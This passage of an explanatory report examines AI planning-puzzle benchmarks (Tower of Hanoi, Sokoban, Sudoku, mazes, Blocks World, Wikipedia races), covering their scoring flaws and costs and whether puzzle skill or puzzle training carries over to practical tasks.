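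The ranking changed from one puzzle to the next. GPT-5 Pro kept succeeding at higher levels than the other models on Checker Jumping and on Boolean satisfiability, in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did best on River Crossing, where the others often failed from level 2 onwards. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve a level-6 Rubik's Cube. These differences suggest that a larger N doesn't mainly test one general ability to plan, because the same models should then have done best on most puzzles.

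The scoring leaves some doubt about why the models failed. Utsho and colleagues use "collapse" for incomplete or unreadable answers as well as for a steep fall in accuracy, so some of the Hanoi failures may come from models that stopped early.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied how often that happens. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks. A panel of language models then read the models' written working and separated wrong attempts from cases where a model gave up, saying that the solution would be too long. The researchers call giving up for this reason "context anxiety".

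| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two models at the centre of Apple's study, gave up on nearly all of the largest puzzles. Chan and Goedecke had noticed this behaviour in individual answers, and these results show how often it happens. A score on large Hanoi puzzles can therefore reflect both how reliably a model carries out the moves and whether it tries to write them all down. The second factor matters much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which usually tried and got the answer wrong.

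Igbinedion and colleagues blame poor estimates of length. Models that expressed concern about length overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24 percent, while the rest underestimated by 19 percent. But the researchers asked for the estimate after the answer was finished, so the result doesn't establish that a bad forecast made the model stop. They also treat every puzzle as well within the token limits, although a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi is borderline for a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens, so concern about running out of room is reasonable there. The habit seems easy to change, since further training on correct solutions without such statements cut it by more than half.

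Researchers still use small versions of the puzzle too. *A 3D Characterization Framework for Intelligent Sequential Decision Making* (October 2026) tests a special-purpose solver on two to seven disks. The solver always finds the shortest solution, and its time rises from 12 to 60 seconds. None of these studies shows how many disks the leading language models of late 2026 can manage when they have to write out every move.

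Sokoban seems more likely to get harder as it grows. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid, and a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) point out in *SokoBench* that Sokoban, unlike Tower of Hanoi, can't be solved by a simple repeating pattern. But their test maps remove almost everything that makes Sokoban difficult. Each map is a straight corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. A correct answer is one direction, such as "right", repeated the required number of times.

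The models were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Their accuracy fell sharply when a corridor needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. A corridor requires no planning, and Monti and colleagues observe that most of the errors come from miscounting the squares, yet they interpret the drop as a limit on how far ahead the models can plan. When GPT-5-mini only had to describe the map in PDDL and a classical planner solved it, results improved modestly. The planner nearly always found a solution, but often for a corridor of the wrong length.

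Miscounting also caused the typical errors that Pushkin and Abbé found in Checker Jumping. In both puzzles, a larger N adds a difficulty that has little to do with planning. In the full game of Sokoban, the difficulty comes from the arrangement of boxes and walls, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only a third of the tasks in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

### Sudoku, mazes and pencil puzzles

Sudoku can become harder without becoming larger. The solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A newspaper puzzle and the hardest known one both have 81 cells, so their answers have the same length. Sudoku and mazes are close relatives of planning puzzles such as Blocks World, but the answer is a finished grid instead of a list of moves. They test whether a solver can keep track of many constraints at once, and a program can check the result.

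Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, used two sets of hard puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme contains Sudokus that require long chains of deduction, and Maze-Hard contains 30 × 30 mazes whose shortest route is at least 110 steps long. In April 2026, they tried Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 200 puzzles from each set, and none of the models solved any. In October, they tried newer models on 50 puzzles from each set.

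| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Cost per Sudoku | Maze-Hard | Cost per maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | $1.42 | 26% | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | $1.02 | 26% | $0.29 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | $0.19 | 12% | $0.12 |

Scores rose from zero to two-thirds in six months, which suggests that this test may not stay difficult for long. But part of the rise could have come from the settings. Davis and colleagues report high reasoning effort, a cap of 100,000 tokens and a limit of one hour per puzzle for October, but they give no settings for April. In April, the same three models also scored zero on an early version of Snowflake Sudoku, a variant on a grid of hexagons. The October models solved 96 to 100 percent of a later, harder set of Snowflake Sudoku puzzles.

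Many of the October failures on Sudoku-Extreme were unfinished attempts rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the token cap on 14 of its 23 unsolved puzzles. Six of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's ended in an error on the provider's side, after up to 52 minutes. Leaving out these puzzles raises the scores to 75 percent for Opus, 77 percent for Astra and 56 percent for Sol. But the puzzles that ran longest were probably among the hardest, so the models might have failed some of them anyway.

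The maze scores have a more basic problem because the scoring counted valid routes as failures if they were longer than necessary. Each model submitted 14 to 21 such routes, although the prompt asked only for a path from start to goal. If Davis and colleagues had accepted any valid path, every model's score would have more than doubled. Another 16 to 18 answers per model were malformed grids, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. Here again the models miscounted a long row of similar symbols, and a smaller maze or numbered columns might have avoided the error.

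The network that gives the paper its title solves both sets almost perfectly, though its Sudoku version has only 800,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of what a language model has. After 13 minutes of training on 1,000 puzzles, it solved 99.99 percent of the 422,786 test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. Low scores for language models therefore don't show a limit of neural networks in general, and dedicated training can make even a very hard puzzle routine.

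Waugh tests models up to early 2026 on a wider range of grid puzzles. When models had to give the whole solution in one answer, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did best, each solving about 27 percent of the 300 puzzles. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3 percent with reasoning switched off and 27 percent at the highest reasoning setting, so the score depends heavily on how much reasoning the experimenter allows.

Models did better when they could make moves one at a time and ask a program which rule they had broken. On the 84 puzzles that GPT-5.2 attempted both ways, its success rate rose from 20 to 56 percent. Even so, 49 percent of the puzzles in the benchmark remained unsolved by any model with either method. These puzzles are mostly of ordinary size, with a median of 54 moves, so a puzzle can be too hard for a model without requiring an enormous number of moves.

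### What a large puzzle costs

Supporters of puzzles are right that people can generate puzzles and check answers at any size, and both cost almost nothing. But the model still has to write the answer, which costs money.

The October results from Davis and colleagues imply prices of about $20 per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Assuming ten tokens per move, these prices give the cost of writing out a Tower of Hanoi solution without any working text.

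| Disks | Tokens | At $20 per million | At $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,230 | $0.20 | $0.51 |
| 13 | 81,910 | $1.64 | $4.10 |
| 15 | 327,670 | $6.55 | $16.38 |
| 20 | 10,485,750 | $210 | $524 |

Testing one model on 20 disks, with 25 attempts as in Apple's study, would cost between $5,000 and $13,000. Answers exceed the token limit at fewer than 20 disks, and doubling the limit makes room for only one more disk. A system such as MAKER avoids the limit but needs several replies per move. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the same budget would pay for tests with only three more disks.

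Costs rise much more slowly with puzzle size in Blocks World than in Tower of Hanoi, because Blocks World plans grow roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. After the same fall in price, a fixed budget would cover about ten times as many blocks. At the lower of the two prices, the working text for a 1,000-step plan would cost about a dollar, assuming Gemini's rate of 47 tokens per step.

Puzzles that require a long search can be expensive even when the answer is short. In Waugh's tests where models could check their moves, an attempt by GPT-5.2 at its highest setting cost $9.74 on average, or about $17 per puzzle solved. At that price, testing one model on ten puzzle sizes with 25 attempts each would cost more than $2,400. Across all models in Waugh's tests with move checking, half of the attempts took longer than 17 minutes, and the longest took over 14 hours.

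Long attempts also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning ability. When Waugh asked GPT-5.2 for whole solutions at the highest setting, 35 percent of the requests failed without returning an answer. These failures all came after one to four hours, which suggests a time limit on the provider's servers. About 42 percent of the returned answers were correct, compared with the reported 27 percent of all requests. Such limits affect the score more as puzzles grow, and an experimenter who doesn't report these failures separately will mistake them for a limit of the model.

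### Adding difficulty without length

Raising N beyond about ten disks in Tower of Hanoi does little more than make the test longer. This can still be useful for measuring how many routine steps a model can carry out without an error, since some practical work requires that, but it won't make the puzzle a test of finding a plan again. Larger Blocks World puzzles did distinguish between models for about two years, but as long as any valid plan counts, they too mostly test how well a model keeps track of a long, simple procedure.

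A better way to keep Blocks World useful would be to vary the arrangement of the blocks while keeping the length of the shortest plan constant. A designer could take 100-block puzzles whose shortest plans all have the same number of moves and sort them by how many deadlocks overlap. The score would be the share of a model's plans that are as short as possible, or the number of extra moves it makes. If a model does worse as the overlap increases, the cause can't be that the puzzles require longer plans. Interleaved Harvest is a step in this direction, and it exposed a weakness in Gemini's plans that adding more towers to the simpler series had not.

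Harder puzzles are more difficult to score. A simulator can confirm that a plan works, but not that it is the shortest. Bohnet and colleagues had a formula for the minimum length only because they had ruled out the arrangements that make Blocks World hard. For puzzles with many overlapping deadlocks, the designer needs a program that finds the shortest plan. Because the problem is NP-hard, that program will take too long once the puzzles are large enough, so size is also limited by what the examiner can solve. This limit still allows large puzzles, since Slaney and Thiébaux's program could already handle about 150 blocks in 2001. A plan for that many blocks has at most 300 moves, or 600 actions, which a model can write in around 6,000 tokens for a few cents.

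## Do puzzle results carry over to practical tasks?

A company choosing an AI model to schedule meetings might look at puzzle scores because it expects the best puzzle solver to be the best scheduler, or because it hopes that puzzle training has made a model better at other work. It might also reject a model for losing track of the blocks in Blocks World.

Testing many models on both puzzles and practical tasks can support the expectation that the best puzzle solver will also be best at practical tasks, but it can show only a correlation. To find out whether training on puzzles improves practical planning, developers would need to train copies of one model with and without puzzles and compare them on practical tasks. Each model that schedules well but fails at Blocks World weakens the case for rejecting models that do badly on puzzles.

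### Game scores and other test scores

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) contains the most direct attempt to relate game scores to other abilities. It uses six video games, including Tetris, Sokoban and the tile-merging game 2048. The researchers ranked eight models on the games and on 20 other tests. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's rank on a game from its ranks in language, physics, vision, maths and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048.

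The Sokoban figure is less impressive than it looks because the formula has six adjustable numbers, one for each area plus a constant, and only eight models to fit, which makes a close match easy to get. The results also depend on the choice of areas. When the researchers replaced the language and physics tests with tests of knowledge and puzzles, the correlation for 2048 rose to 0.73. The published ranks also seem to contain a labelling error, since they place Llama 4 Maverick first and OpenAI's o3 last on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

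Most of the Sokoban result can be explained more simply by the difference between reasoning models and standard ones. The three standard models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick) all scored zero, while the five reasoning models all scored above zero. Whether a model is a reasoning model has a correlation of about 0.87 with its Sokoban rank. Reasoning models of that period were also generally better at maths and coding, so scores on almost any test that separates the two groups will correlate with Sokoban scores.

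The choice of models matters in the same way in *The Metanym Game* (2026), a test built on a word game. Total scores for 12 models closely followed their GPQA scores. The total includes one score for producing work in the game and another for finding errors in the work of others. The production score helped separate strong models from weak ones, but the leading eight were all competent producers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest GPQA score, was only a middling one. A company usually chooses among a few leading models, so a correlation across strong and weak models may not help it much.

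### A race through Wikipedia

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, tested planning that also requires knowledge of the world. The model starts on one Wikipedia page, such as "Banana", and has to reach another, such as "Ferrari", by following links, with a limit of 30 clicks. It sees the titles of up to 50 links and a list of the pages it has visited, but not the article text.

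The model can see a page's links only after opening it, so unlike a Blocks World solver, it can't work out the result of every move in advance. It has to guess which page is likely to lead towards the target. The shortest route takes three or four clicks in an easy race, five or six in a medium one and seven or eight in a hard one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 29 models, winning 96 percent of the easy races, 69.8 percent of the medium ones and 29 percent of the hard ones.

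Five of the models also attempted the 360 new planning tasks of Corrêa and colleagues, so their scores can be set side by side.

| Model | First released | Planning tasks solved | Medium races won | Hard races won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 157 | 54.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 161 | 56.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 205 | 60.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 233 | 66.0% | 23.0% |
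| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 245 | 69.8% | 29.0% |

Results on the planning tasks have a correlation of 0.97 with results in the medium races and 0.81 with those in the hard races. But ranking the models by release date gives exactly the same order, which weakens the evidence for puzzles. Picking the newest model would have predicted the medium races equally well.

Newer models tend to be better than older ones at many tasks, so scores on almost any two tests will be correlated across models of different ages. To find out whether puzzle scores help predict practical performance beyond this general trend, researchers would have to compare models of the same age. They could also check whether a model that is unusually good at puzzles for its age is also unusually good at practical work.

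GPT-5.2's results hint at how such a comparison might turn out. It tied for first among the 51 models on Waugh's logic puzzles but won only 50.7 percent of the medium races, a smaller share than the older GPT-5. The settings may explain part of this. Waugh's result came from the highest reasoning setting, while in the races GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,000 tokens per click and GPT-5 about 1,800.

Ziomek and colleagues also tried to separate planning from knowledge. They showed the models 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia pages and asked whether the first page links to the second. Among standard models, accuracy on these questions predicted success in the races fairly well. Reasoning models won up to 20 percentage points more often than standard models with similar knowledge, which the researchers attribute to better planning. The exception was GPT-5 Mini, which did no better than expected from its knowledge.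 This too is a correlation, and reasoning models differ from standard ones in more than their ability to plan.

How the models lost is more informative than their scores. The researchers read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models usually began sensibly by heading for a broad topic with many links. When that failed, they often went in loops instead of trying a new route, even though the prompt listed the pages they had already visited. Su and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Tower of Hanoi. Poor recovery from a wrong turn therefore isn't limited to that puzzle, although a Wikipedia race is also a game rather than a practical task.

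### Calendars, meetings and trips

Natural Plan, a benchmark from Google, is closer to office work. In its calendar tasks, the model finds a time when several people are free. In the meeting tasks, it plans a day of travelling to see friends who are each available only at certain times. In the trip tasks, it plans a route through several cities, with a set number of days in each and only direct flights. The prompt supplies all the facts, so the tasks lack the hidden problems and changing wishes of a real trip.

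In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on both Natural Plan and four sets of puzzles from PlanBench, including Mystery Blocksworld. The table shows success rates without outside tools.

| | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, average of four sets | 76.6% | 27.8% | 97.6% |
| Calendars | 88.0% | 82.9% | 93.0% |
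| Meetings | 24.0% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Trips | 2.0% | 5.3% | 98.4% |

GPT-5 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the puzzles and slightly higher on the calendar tasks, but far lower on the meeting tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was much better than GPT-5.4 at the puzzles but no better at the meeting tasks. Three models are too few to calculate a useful correlation, but the reversal between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.4 on the meeting tasks is too large to be chance.

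GPT-5.4's scores probably reflect the test more than the model's limits. Its predecessor, GPT-5, solved more than half of the much larger tasks used by Corrêa and colleagues. GPT-5.4 may have scored low because it answered with little or no working text, a condition that sharply lowered GPT-5.2's score in Waugh's tests.

The scoring also raises doubt. GPT-5 Mini judged whether each plan matched a stored answer, so a valid trip with a different route might not match. La Malfa and colleagues themselves warn that judging by a language model is fragile. They also describe Natural Plan as already saturated, which doesn't fit a score of 5.3 percent on trips.

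In the same study, the researchers had the models translate each task into PDDL and pass it to a classical planner. GPT-5.4 then solved every puzzle in three of the four PlanBench sets and 90 percent in the other. Its Natural Plan scores hardly changed, at 85.3 percent for calendars, 81.3 percent for meetings and 3.3 percent for trips. Because only the method differed, this comparison shows that a system can become nearly perfect at the puzzles without getting better at scheduling. The weaker GPT-5 Mini did benefit, and its success rate on meetings rose from 24 to 53.3 percent.

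### Training with and without puzzles

Training experiments avoid the problem of comparing models of different ages. Researchers train copies of one model on different material and give them the same tests. They usually use small open models, because training a leading one costs far more.

*SynLogic* (2025) has one of the cleanest comparisons. It presents a collection of 35 kinds of logic task, each with a program that checks the answers. The researchers trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model on maths and programming problems, and another for the same number of steps on a mixture that also included 17,000 logic tasks.

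| Test | Maths and code | Maths, code and logic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (mixed reasoning) | 18.5% | 28.6% |
| KOR-Bench (logic with new rules) | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2% | 57.5% |

The large gains are on the two tests closest to the training material, and the researchers acknowledge that some kinds of task appear in both the training material and the tests. The gains elsewhere are tiny. The 1.3-point gain on AIME is less than half a problem out of 30. But the model got no worse at maths or code, even though the logic tasks took up training time that would otherwise have gone to them.

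In a separate run, the researchers trained the same base model on logic tasks alone. Its AIME score rose from 4.5 to 19.6 percent, about half the improvement that the maths and programming problems produced. Much of this gain may come from practice at working through any problem at length, which is useful but doesn't require puzzles.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested that possibility more directly. They trained four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one area, and measured each copy's performance in all four areas. The logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. The table shows gains in percentage points.

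| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training in the study raised the maths score, and puzzle training raised it least, by 18.2 points, so the gain is not strong evidence of transfer from puzzles to maths. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned a lot of maths from its original training text, and that practice of almost any kind helped it use that knowledge.

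The 18.5-point gain in science could come mostly from the model learning to give answers in the required form, without any improvement in scientific reasoning. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing gives 25 percent. The model went from 10.7 percent to 29.2 percent. It probably started below the guessing rate because many of its early answers were not in the required form.

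The last column of the table shows that training on maths, science or logic hardly improved the puzzle score, although it improved other things a great deal. A developer could therefore make a model much better at maths and still see a low puzzle score.

Puzzle training also lowered a model's maths score. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on maths and then on puzzles, it scored 4 points lower than after maths alone. When they trained it on puzzles first, it scored 3.1 points lower. On a test of 500 problems, that is a drop of about 15 to 20 problems.

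#### Four puzzles and olympiad maths

The most promising result for transfer comes from *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a version of OLMo3-7B, a small model with fully public training data, on just four kinds of logic puzzle, then gave it 100 very hard maths problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right.

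1. Before any puzzle training, the model solved 16 of the 100 problems.
2. The researchers trained it to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model, which raised the number to 23.
3. They then used reinforcement learning, with a program checking the puzzle answers, and it rose to 29.
4. In another run of the reinforcement learning stage, they gave an extra reward for correct solutions that took an unusual route. This version solved 36.

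To find out what had changed, the researchers trained a small classifier to label parts of the model's working by activity, such as calculating, checking, trying an idea or backtracking. After the imitation stage, the model did much more checking on maths problems, although it had practised only on puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made it calculate and check for longer, but it tried new ideas about 70 percent less often and backtracked about 80 percent less. The extra reward largely restored both habits. This is a plausible reason for the transfer, since abandoning a bad approach can help with both puzzles and maths.

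The experiment doesn't show that the puzzles caused the whole gain. In the imitation stage, the model learned to reason like a stronger model that had trained on maths. Imitating the stronger model's solutions to law questions or crosswords might have helped as much, and the study didn't test this. The reinforcement learning stage is better evidence, but without the extra reward it raised the number of problems solved by only six. The extra reward also helped much less when the model had a single attempt, as it often would in practical use.

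#### Sokoban and an online shop

None of these tests requires the model to act in a real or simulated world, but the training experiment in *lmgame-Bench* does. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small versions of Sokoban or Tetris and then tested it on several other tasks. In WebShop, the most practical of them, the model searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a description.

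| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World, described in text | 64.7% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| Blocks World, two-dimensional version | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| WebShop | 7.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% |

Sokoban training more than tripled the model's score on the two-dimensional Blocks World but did not change its score on the text version. If the model had become a better planner in general, both scores should have risen. The model may instead have become better at reading a layout of symbols, which Sokoban and the two-dimensional version both require.

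The improvement in WebShop is the best sign here of transfer to practical work, but familiarity with the format could also explain it. WebShop and the training games both require the model to act in turns and to write its thoughts and actions in a fixed format, and WebShop scores were highest when the training and testing prompts had the same format. A fair control would be a copy of the model trained in that format on something unrelated to planning. The researchers trained a copy on school maths problems, and it improved little or not at all on the games and Blocks World, but they did not report its WebShop score.

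The same training made the model worse at writing database queries.

#### Mixed and negative results

Larger projects report benefits that are harder to attribute to puzzles. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Enigmata* that adding their puzzles to the training of Seed1.5-Thinking, a large reasoning model, improved its results on AIME and GPQA Diamond. *Enigmata* has 36 kinds of puzzle, each with programs that generate new puzzles and check the answers. But as Maniparambil and colleagues point out, the training in the main Enigmata experiments also included maths problems, so the puzzles may not account for all of the improvement in maths.

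Faulty puzzles can also affect these results. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) lists faults in Enigmata that had to be repaired before use. The crosswords contained made-up filler letters. In two other kinds of puzzle, the checker accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid, so a model in training would receive no reward for some correct answers. Yang and colleagues drew their puzzles from the same collection, so such faults may have weakened their puzzle results.

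In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), the effect on maths depended on which puzzles the researchers added. Training on their automatically varied versions of Enigmata puzzles gave an AIME 2025 score 4.9 points higher than training on the originals, with almost the same number of examples and the same number of training steps. But AIME scores fell by 3.9 to 5 points when they added ARC-AGI puzzles, which involve inferring a rule from coloured grids, to a mixture of maths and logic tasks. Each difference is about one and a half AIME problems.

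Transfer can fail even between one puzzle and another. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) describes models that handle both images and text. Training them on one of three kinds of puzzle improved their performance on that kind but not on the other two, and sometimes made it worse on those. Training on all three together improved performance on all three. Ziomek and colleagues found a similar result within a single game. Their training raised success in easy Wikipedia races by about 40 percent, helped less as the races got harder, and had no effect on the hardest.

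*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 puzzle generators with matching checkers, covering algebra, logic, games and more. The experiments suggest combining such puzzles with other training data. Adding puzzles to maths and code did little harm in the SynLogic experiment and helped a little. Training on a narrow set of puzzles often improved performance only on that set.

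### Failing a puzzle and succeeding elsewhere

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows that a language model that fails an easy task can still succeed at a harder one. A person usually wouldn't, since someone who can't solve a small sliding puzzle won't solve a large one.

Bhatia trained a small model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each solution started from a random arrangement. The model then solved 99.9 percent of new random boards, often in dozens of moves. When he gave it a board one move from the solution, it made several wrong moves and then an illegal one. It did the same with a board that was already solved, and it assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent.

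The reason is that the training examples gave the model no practice starting from an easy board. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million examples would probably contain none. Every training solution passed through an almost solved board near the end, but the text recorded only the moves, not the board they led to.

Bhatia's model was trained only on this puzzle, unlike models trained on most of the web. Still, the experiment shows why failure at a task people find easy is weak evidence that a model will fail at a harder one. The easier task may be less common in the model's training data than the harder one.

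Leading models show larger mismatches. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 failed most of the large mazes used by Davis and colleagues, often because it miscounted a row. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a form that a computer could check step by step. It would have been a serious mistake for a company to rule out Claude for mathematics because of its maze results.

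In the maze test, one miscounted row ruined the answer, but a mathematician working with a proof checker can find a faulty step and have the model try again. Much practical work, such as programming with automatic tests, is more like working with a proof checker in this respect.

#### Reliability on simple tasks

Simple failures still matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) begins with the same contrast between advanced mathematics and elementary mistakes, but treats the mistakes as a problem for practical use. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 simple questions in groups of four closely related ones. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

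The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When passing a group of related questions required answering all of them correctly on every attempt, the same five passed 85.8 percent of the groups on average. All five could get every group right at least some of the time, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently. The weakest model's share of groups passed was 80 percentage points lower when it had to be right every time than when it had to be right only some of the time.

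These figures don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in at least one of four attempts. About 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, a weakness that a puzzle described in words wouldn't reveal. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than it did with text.

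Small error rates add up in long tasks, as they do in a long list of Hanoi moves. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time. If a program can recognise every wrong step and let the model try once more, the chance rises to about 98 percent. The model is no more reliable in the second case, so the improvement depends on catching its errors. In the Lisbon trip, nobody may notice a misread passport date until the airport.

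A puzzle failure is most useful as a warning when the practical task contains the same kind of step. A model that miscounts long rows of symbols in a maze may also miscount columns in a table, and a company considering the model can test that directly. The maze failure is much weaker evidence about whether the model can write a program or choose a good time for a meeting.

#### Tower tests in people

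Psychologists have faced a similar question about people. In 1982, the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced the Tower of London, a puzzle related to Tower of Hanoi that uses coloured balls on three pegs of different heights. He used it to study planning in patients with frontal lobe damage, and it has become a common clinical test.

A poor puzzle score may not reflect poor planning. Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman found in 1995 that patients with frontal lobe damage did worse than healthy people on Tower of Hanoi, but doubted that poor planning was the cause. They thought the patients had trouble with moves that temporarily take a disk away from its goal. Good scores can also miss practical difficulties. In 1991, Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients who did well on many laboratory tests but could not organise a simple set of errands in a shopping street. Three cases can't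 show how common this is, but they gave clinicians a reason to also observe patients doing real errands.
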